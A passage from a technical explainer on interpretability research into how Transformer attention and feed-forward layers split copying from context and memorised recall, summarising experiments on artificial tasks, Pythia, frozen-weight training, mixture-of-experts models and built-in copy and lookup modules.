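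The experiment doesn't fully establish suppression. It measures the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, so the feed-forward outputs from the normal run might have added "Tokyo" instead of leaving out "Paris". In either case, the feed-forward outputs depend on what attention has read.

The earlier picture holds in part for these newer models. Feed-forward layers at the subject still support the learned answer, and the prompt's answer still has to arrive through attention. But attention can favor either answer. It can weaken the recalled fact before it reaches the last position, deliver the fact there if it survives, or suppress the prompt's answer after it has been copied there. When a model answers "Warsaw" despite the prompt, attention may have contributed as much to that answer as it would have to "London".

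## Whether training itself produces the division

Studying a trained model can show which layers copy and which recall, but not why. If the design forced this division, a model whose feed-forward layers couldn't learn would store nothing. If the division were an accident, it should vary from one training run to the next. Training might also favour the division without requiring it, in which case changing the architecture or the data could change which layers do each job. Researchers have tested these possibilities by training small models on artificial tasks, where they control what there is to copy and remember.

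### Which layer learns what first

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) made copying and memory compete for the same prediction. Their text uses 65 ordinary characters, one of which is a trigger, and one noise token. For each sequence, they pick a target character at random. Every trigger is followed by the target half the time and by the noise token the other half. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict the next token. Because the target varies between sequences, the model can find it only in the context. The noise token is always the same, so the model can learn to expect it after the trigger, much as a language model learns to expect "the" after "of".

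A two-layer Transformer trained on this text correctly gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5. When Chen and colleagues removed its second feed-forward layer, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer had learned to attend to earlier targets and skip the noise tokens, although both follow the trigger equally often. The attention layers had therefore learned to copy the target, while the second feed-forward layer had learned to predict the noise token after the trigger.

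Within about five training steps, the model predicted the noise token almost every time. The induction circuit that finds the target formed more slowly.

To explain this order, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer side by side. The scores at the last position $T$ are

$$W_U W_F\, h_T + W_U W_V \sum_{t\le T} a_t\, h_t$$

where $W_F$ is the feed-forward matrix and $a_t$ the attention weight on position $t$. All the trainable matrices start at zero. Let $N$ be the number of ordinary characters and $\alpha$ the share of noise, so $N = 65$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ in the experiment above.

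1. At the start, the model gives each of the $N+1$ tokens the same probability and attends equally to every position. A training step raises a token's score in proportion to how much more often it is the right answer than the model predicts. For the noise token, the difference is $\alpha - 1/(N+1)$, or about 0.48. Any one ordinary character is right in only 0.8% of sequences, so its score falls slightly.
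2. The feed-forward layer reads only the last position, which always holds the trigger. Every example therefore strengthens the same link in $W_F$, from the trigger to the noise token, by an average of about $\alpha$.
3. The attention layer reads the average of the whole sequence. A particular character makes up only about $1/N$ of that average, so the link in $W_V$ from that character to the noise token grows by about $\alpha/N$, or 0.008. The average also differs between sequences, and this variation (the gradient noise) can drown out such a small signal. Attention needs a number of examples proportional to $N$ to learn the link reliably, while the feed-forward layer needs only a few.
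4. The matrix that decides where to attend, $W_{QK}$, doesn't change at all in the first step. While $W_V$ is zero, it makes no difference where the head attends. Once $W_V$ has learned something, the changes to $W_{QK}$ are still only of order $1/N^2$.

The feed-forward layer thus learns the noise token before attention has learned much. But by the same theorem, attention could also learn the noise token in one step, given enough examples and a learning rate about $N$ times higher.

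Chen and colleagues also prove, for the simplified model, that attention then learns to favour the targets over the noise tokens. After the first step, $W_V$ links the noise token to itself less strongly than it links ordinary characters to the noise token, because noise tokens are rarer. While the model still predicts too little noise, attending to a noise token helps less than attending to something else, so training reduces the attention it gets. Chen and colleagues say that this proof would give the opposite result if the noise token were more common than the other characters. Their explanation of why feed-forward layers learn the habit first is therefore more robust than their explanation of why attention ignores the noise token.

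Variations on the architecture gave less clear results. When the second feed-forward layer was linear and the first was not, removing either improved the predictions, but removing the first helped more. In a model with no feed-forward layers, the attention matrices seem to have learned both the copying and the noise association. Chen and colleagues could remove a little of the noise association by simplifying one of these matrices, but simplifying the matrix too much ruined the copying.

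### "Madrid is located in"

Pretrained models have habits too. After "Madrid is located in", Pythia 1B's most likely next word is "the". To find out whether a feed-forward layer was responsible, Chen and colleagues used an existing method called LASER, which simplifies a weight matrix without retraining. Any matrix is a sum of outer products, which one can sort by size:

$$W = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

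LASER keeps only the largest terms. For this prompt, Chen and colleagues kept 1.25% of the possible terms in the input matrix of the last feed-forward layer:

| Next word | Probability before truncation | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

Part of the gain for "Spain" is automatic, since probabilities must sum to one. If the truncation had only removed support for "the" and "a" and left the relative probabilities of all other words unchanged, "Spain" would have risen to about 0.18. The actual figure is 0.300, so the missing terms had also been lowering the probability of "Spain" relative to other words.

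"The" is a reasonable answer here, because the full model continues with "the north of Spain". The truncation changed which reasonable continuation ranked first, and the full model also produces "Spain" when the prompt ends in "the country of". Chen and colleagues also searched for the layer and amount of truncation that worked best, so the result doesn't describe a typical feed-forward layer.

The example is compatible with the memory view, even though removing feed-forward weights makes a fact easier to recall. Chen and colleagues divide the roles of the two kinds of layer in an unusual way, calling a prediction a "distributional association" if it depends only on the last token and "in-context reasoning" if it combines several tokens. By that definition, naming Madrid's country is reasoning, although "Spain" doesn't appear in the prompt and the model must have learned it in training. The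 experiment shows that the last feed-forward layer promotes generic words, which fits Balogh's findings about the last layer of GPT-2 small. The link from Madrid to Spain could still come from earlier feed-forward layers, which the truncation didn't change.

The order of learning in Pythia resembles that in the artificial task. Three Pythia models learned to predict "the" after prepositions within about ten training steps. On indirect-object sentences like the Mary and John example, Pythia 1B began to prefer the right name only after about 2,000 steps. At 14,000 steps, the right name was 2.3 times as likely as "the", and truncating a feed-forward layer raised that ratio to 12.3. The timing in Pythia is weaker evidence than the artificial task, because "the" is also much more common in the training text and simpler to predict.

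Truncation has mixed effects on harder problems. It raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt included one worked example, but lowered it from 82.7% to 82.3% with eight. Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.4 points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight. Perhaps the extra examples already steer a model away from generic continuations, so truncation has little left to correct and only does harm.

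### Training with some parts frozen

Another way to find out what a part is needed for is to leave it at its random starting weights while the rest of the model trains. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared a standard model based on Llama with three restricted ones:

- In the first, the feed-forward weights stay frozen.
- In the second, the query and key matrices stay frozen, but the value matrices can learn.
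- In the third, called MixiT, the attention pattern itself is random and fixed, so every position mixes in the others in the same proportions whatever the text says.

They gave each model a retrieval task with up to 30 pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one pair, where the model had to supply the second. A memory task used 262,144 random pairs, each with one of 512 possible answers. Storing one answer takes $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits, so Dong and colleagues measured storage as

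$$\text{bits per parameter} = \frac{9 \times 262{,}144 \times \text{accuracy}}{\text{number of trainable parameters}}$$

| Model | Retrieval accuracy | Memory accuracy | Trainable parameters (memory task) | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen feed-forward layers | 100% | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |
| Frozen queries and keys | 97.01% | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
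| Fixed random attention (MixiT) | 11.24% | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |

The retrieval results closely fit the view that attention copies from context. Models could still retrieve when their feed-forward layers were frozen, but not when their attention pattern was fixed. MixiT scored 11%, which is no better than picking one of the listed answers at random (about 13%).

The 97% with frozen queries and keys is more surprising, since those matrices determine where a head attends. But attention scores also depend on the vectors these matrices multiply, and training can still change those vectors. A model can learn embeddings and value matrices that produce vectors with the right matches under a random $W_{QK}$. Dong and colleagues found a complete induction circuit in one of these models. They also prove that a single layer with random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which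 each output depends only on the current and earlier positions. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights, and the frozen model's accuracy fell faster than the standard model's as the number of pairs grew.

The results for ordinary text are similar. On educational web pages, freezing the query and key matrices raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.16 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a tenth. Using a fixed random attention pattern raised the loss to 4.08, which lowers that probability by nearly two thirds. A language model needs attention that depends on the text, but it can do fairly well without training the query and key matrices, which seem most responsible for that dependence.

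On the memory task, freezing the feed-forward layers reduced performance the most, even after allowing for the smaller number of trainable parameters. But the model still learned 19% of the pairs, about a hundred times as many as it would get by guessing. The trainable attention matrices and embeddings must have stored them, perhaps with help from the random feed-forward layers, which still transform their input. This result is expected from Nichani and colleagues' theorem, in which either kind of layer can store facts.

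Learned attention also contributes to memory. The query and key matrices make up only 8% of the standard model's parameters, yet freezing them reduced the number of pairs learned by 31%. Dong and colleagues conclude that both kinds of layer store knowledge together, with feed-forward layers storing more of it. The standard model's score may understate its capacity, because it learned every pair it was given.

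### Swapping weights to restore forgotten sequences

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained Transformers on data that a model can only memorise. The data consisted of 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, some of which appeared far more often than others. Because the bits are random, a model can predict the next one better than chance only if it recognises the sequence from the bits it has read so far.

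After 40,000 steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance, but the models learned the new set much faster than the old one. The largest one-layer model memorised some of the new sequences after seeing them once. Random sequences share no content, so the models must have carried over a skill at memorising, which the researchers call meta-memorization.

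To locate the memories, they used one-layer models that had learned the second set of sequences and forgotten the first. They combined the attention weights from the end of training with the feed-forward weights saved just before the switch to the second set. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set better than chance. The old feed-forward weights evidently held information about particular sequences, and the newer attention weights still produced vectors that the old feed-forward weights could use.

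The old feed-forward weights only partly restored recall. The attention weights may have stored some of the lost memories, or they may have changed how they encode a sequence, so that the old feed-forward weights worked less well with the new encoding. Testing the opposite hybrid, with old attention and new feed-forward weights, would help to distinguish these explanations. If it also recalled the old sequences, attention must have stored part of them.

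Nguyen and colleagues then examined what information attention supplies. They ran a model on 1,000 sequences that were not in its training data and trained linear classifiers to identify each sequence from the model's internal vectors. Classifiers using the attention output soon exceeded 80% accuracy and kept improving as the model's training continued. Classifiers using the feed-forward output stayed well below 50% and later got worse, presumably because that output has to encode the next bit and can discard the rest.

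In a trained model, many heads attended to the same fixed set of positions, however much of the sequence the model had read. They therefore pass on the same features at every later step, and the feed-forward layer doesn't have to learn to recognise a sequence separately at each position. The features also work for new sequences. When Nguyen and colleagues froze the attention weights at various points in training and trained only the feed-forward layer on a new set of sequences, it learned better if the attention output was easier to classify. This is a correlation, and larger models did better on both measures, but it fits the idea that attention learns a reusable way to encode sequences and the feed-forward layer learns what to store for each one.

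In one control, models whose attention weights were zero throughout training failed to memorise the sequences. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failure follows from the design. Without attention, a feed-forward layer receives only the current bit and its position, which many sequences share.

The order was reversed in the artificial task of Chen and colleagues, where the feed-forward layer learned before attention. There, the trigger alone is enough to predict the noise token half the time, so a feed-forward layer can learn that link immediately. In the random-bit task, a single bit predicts nothing, so the feed-forward layer can store little until attention has learned to describe the sequence. Training seems to start with whatever a feed-forward layer can learn from the current position, while anything that depends on several positions is learned later because it requires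 attention.

Attention and feed-forward layers also divide the work differently in the two tasks. The random sequences contain nothing to copy, yet attention still learned to specialise in supplying features for recall. Real text mixes arbitrary facts with grammar and repetition, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether memorising would speed up in the same way when it competes with learning those patterns.

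### Changing the architecture moves the work

If training only favours the usual division, changing one part of the network should change what the other learns. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, tested this by replacing the feed-forward layer of a one-layer Transformer with a mixture of four experts, each a quarter as wide as the original layer, with one active per token. The total parameter count stayed almost the same, but each token could use only a quarter of the hidden units.

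The model had to add 7 to a three-digit number and give the answer digit by digit. All versions learned this perfectly. Smithline and Mascioli then set the feed-forward output to zero and measured how many digits were still right:

| Feed-forward part | Accuracy after removing it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary layer | 11.9% |
| Ordinary layer, a quarter as wide | 23.7% |
| Four experts, one active, trained router | 44.3% |
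| Four experts, one active, random router | 49.1% |
| Four experts, two active, trained router | 18.7% |

The ordinary model dropped to about the level of guessing, while the model with experts still got almost half the digits right. In that model, attention had learned to do much of the addition. Making the feed-forward layer narrower accounts for about 12 points of the difference. The remaining 21 or so seem to come from splitting it into experts, so that different tokens pass through different weights. A router frozen at random did about as well as a trained one, so the router's choices don't explain the shift. Letting each token use two experts removed most of the effect.

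When Smithline and Mascioli froze the attention weights at random values, the experts learned the addition perfectly, and when they froze the experts instead, attention learned it perfectly. The experts were therefore large enough for the task, and attention took over because of the architecture.

Other tasks allow less of this. In addition modulo 113, an ordinary model reached 100% accuracy with frozen attention but only 3.9% with a frozen feed-forward layer, so the feed-forward layer had to learn. Removing that layer reduced accuracy to 7.5% even in the model with experts. A third task was to count how often each symbol appears in a list. Models with either part frozen could learn this with over 94% accuracy, but normally trained models still failed when their feed-forward output was removed. A task that either part could learn may therefore end up depending on both.

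Smithline and Mascioli don't claim that their figures apply to large models. In their small models, adding a second expert removed most of the shift, and current mixture-of-experts models have many layers and often use several experts per token (four in gpt-oss-120b). The size of the effect also depends on what one holds constant. In a gated version where each token had as many active feed-forward parameters as in the ordinary model, accuracy after removal fell from 41.7% to 18.3%. Even so, findings about ordinary feed-forward layers may not carry over unchanged to mixture-of-experts models.

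A built-in copying module moves work in the other direction, out of the attention layers. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi give a model a second way to produce a word. The module scores the earlier positions in the text, much as an attention head does, and adds up the weights of all positions that hold the same token. This gives a distribution $p_{\text{copy}}$, which the model blends with its ordinary prediction:

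$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}$$

The model learns when to raise $\lambda$. With the module doing much of the copying, the attention layers formed only 4 induction heads instead of the usual 13 to 15.

Godey and Artzi attribute most of the module's benefit to its effect on training. An ordinary model sends its error signal back through the output matrix, which compresses one number per vocabulary token into a much shorter vector. In their small models, this removed over 99% of the signal's size. The copying module provides a second route that loses less of the signal. When they blocked this route during training but kept the module, most of the gains disappeared. The module also gave no benefit to models that read text as single bytes, where the vocabulary is so small that the output matrix loses little. The number of induction heads in an ordinary model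 may therefore depend partly on how hard it is to learn copying through the output matrix.

Engineers have also built in memory. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a table that the Chinese company DeepSeek added to mixture-of-experts models. It stores vectors for short runs of tokens, such as the pieces of a name, and retrieves them from the last few tokens without any computation by attention or feed-forward layers. The model then compares the retrieved vector with the residual stream to decide how much of it to use:

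$$\text{output} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar h\cdot \bar k}{\sqrt d}\right) v$$

Here $\bar h$ is the normalised vector at the current position, and $\bar k$ and $v$ are a key and a value calculated from the table entry. If the entry doesn't suit the context, for example when a name has two meanings, the factor is close to zero.

The best models gave 20% to 25% of their inactive parameters to the table and the rest to experts when total parameters and computation per token were held constant. Giving all of them to the table hurt performance, because looking up fixed phrases can't replace computation that depends on the context. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the table raised scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU by 3.4 points, but raised scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, by 5.0 points. Accuracy at finding several items in a long text rose from 84.2% to 97.0%.

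According to Cheng and colleagues, these gains occur because early layers no longer have to assemble common names and phrases, and attention can concentrate on distant parts of the text. The benchmark scores fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a better model might improve at long texts for other reasons. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram tables in two of its blocks, so the design is now used outside the laboratory. In such a model, a fact may be stored in the tables, and a search limited to attention and feed-forward weights could miss it.
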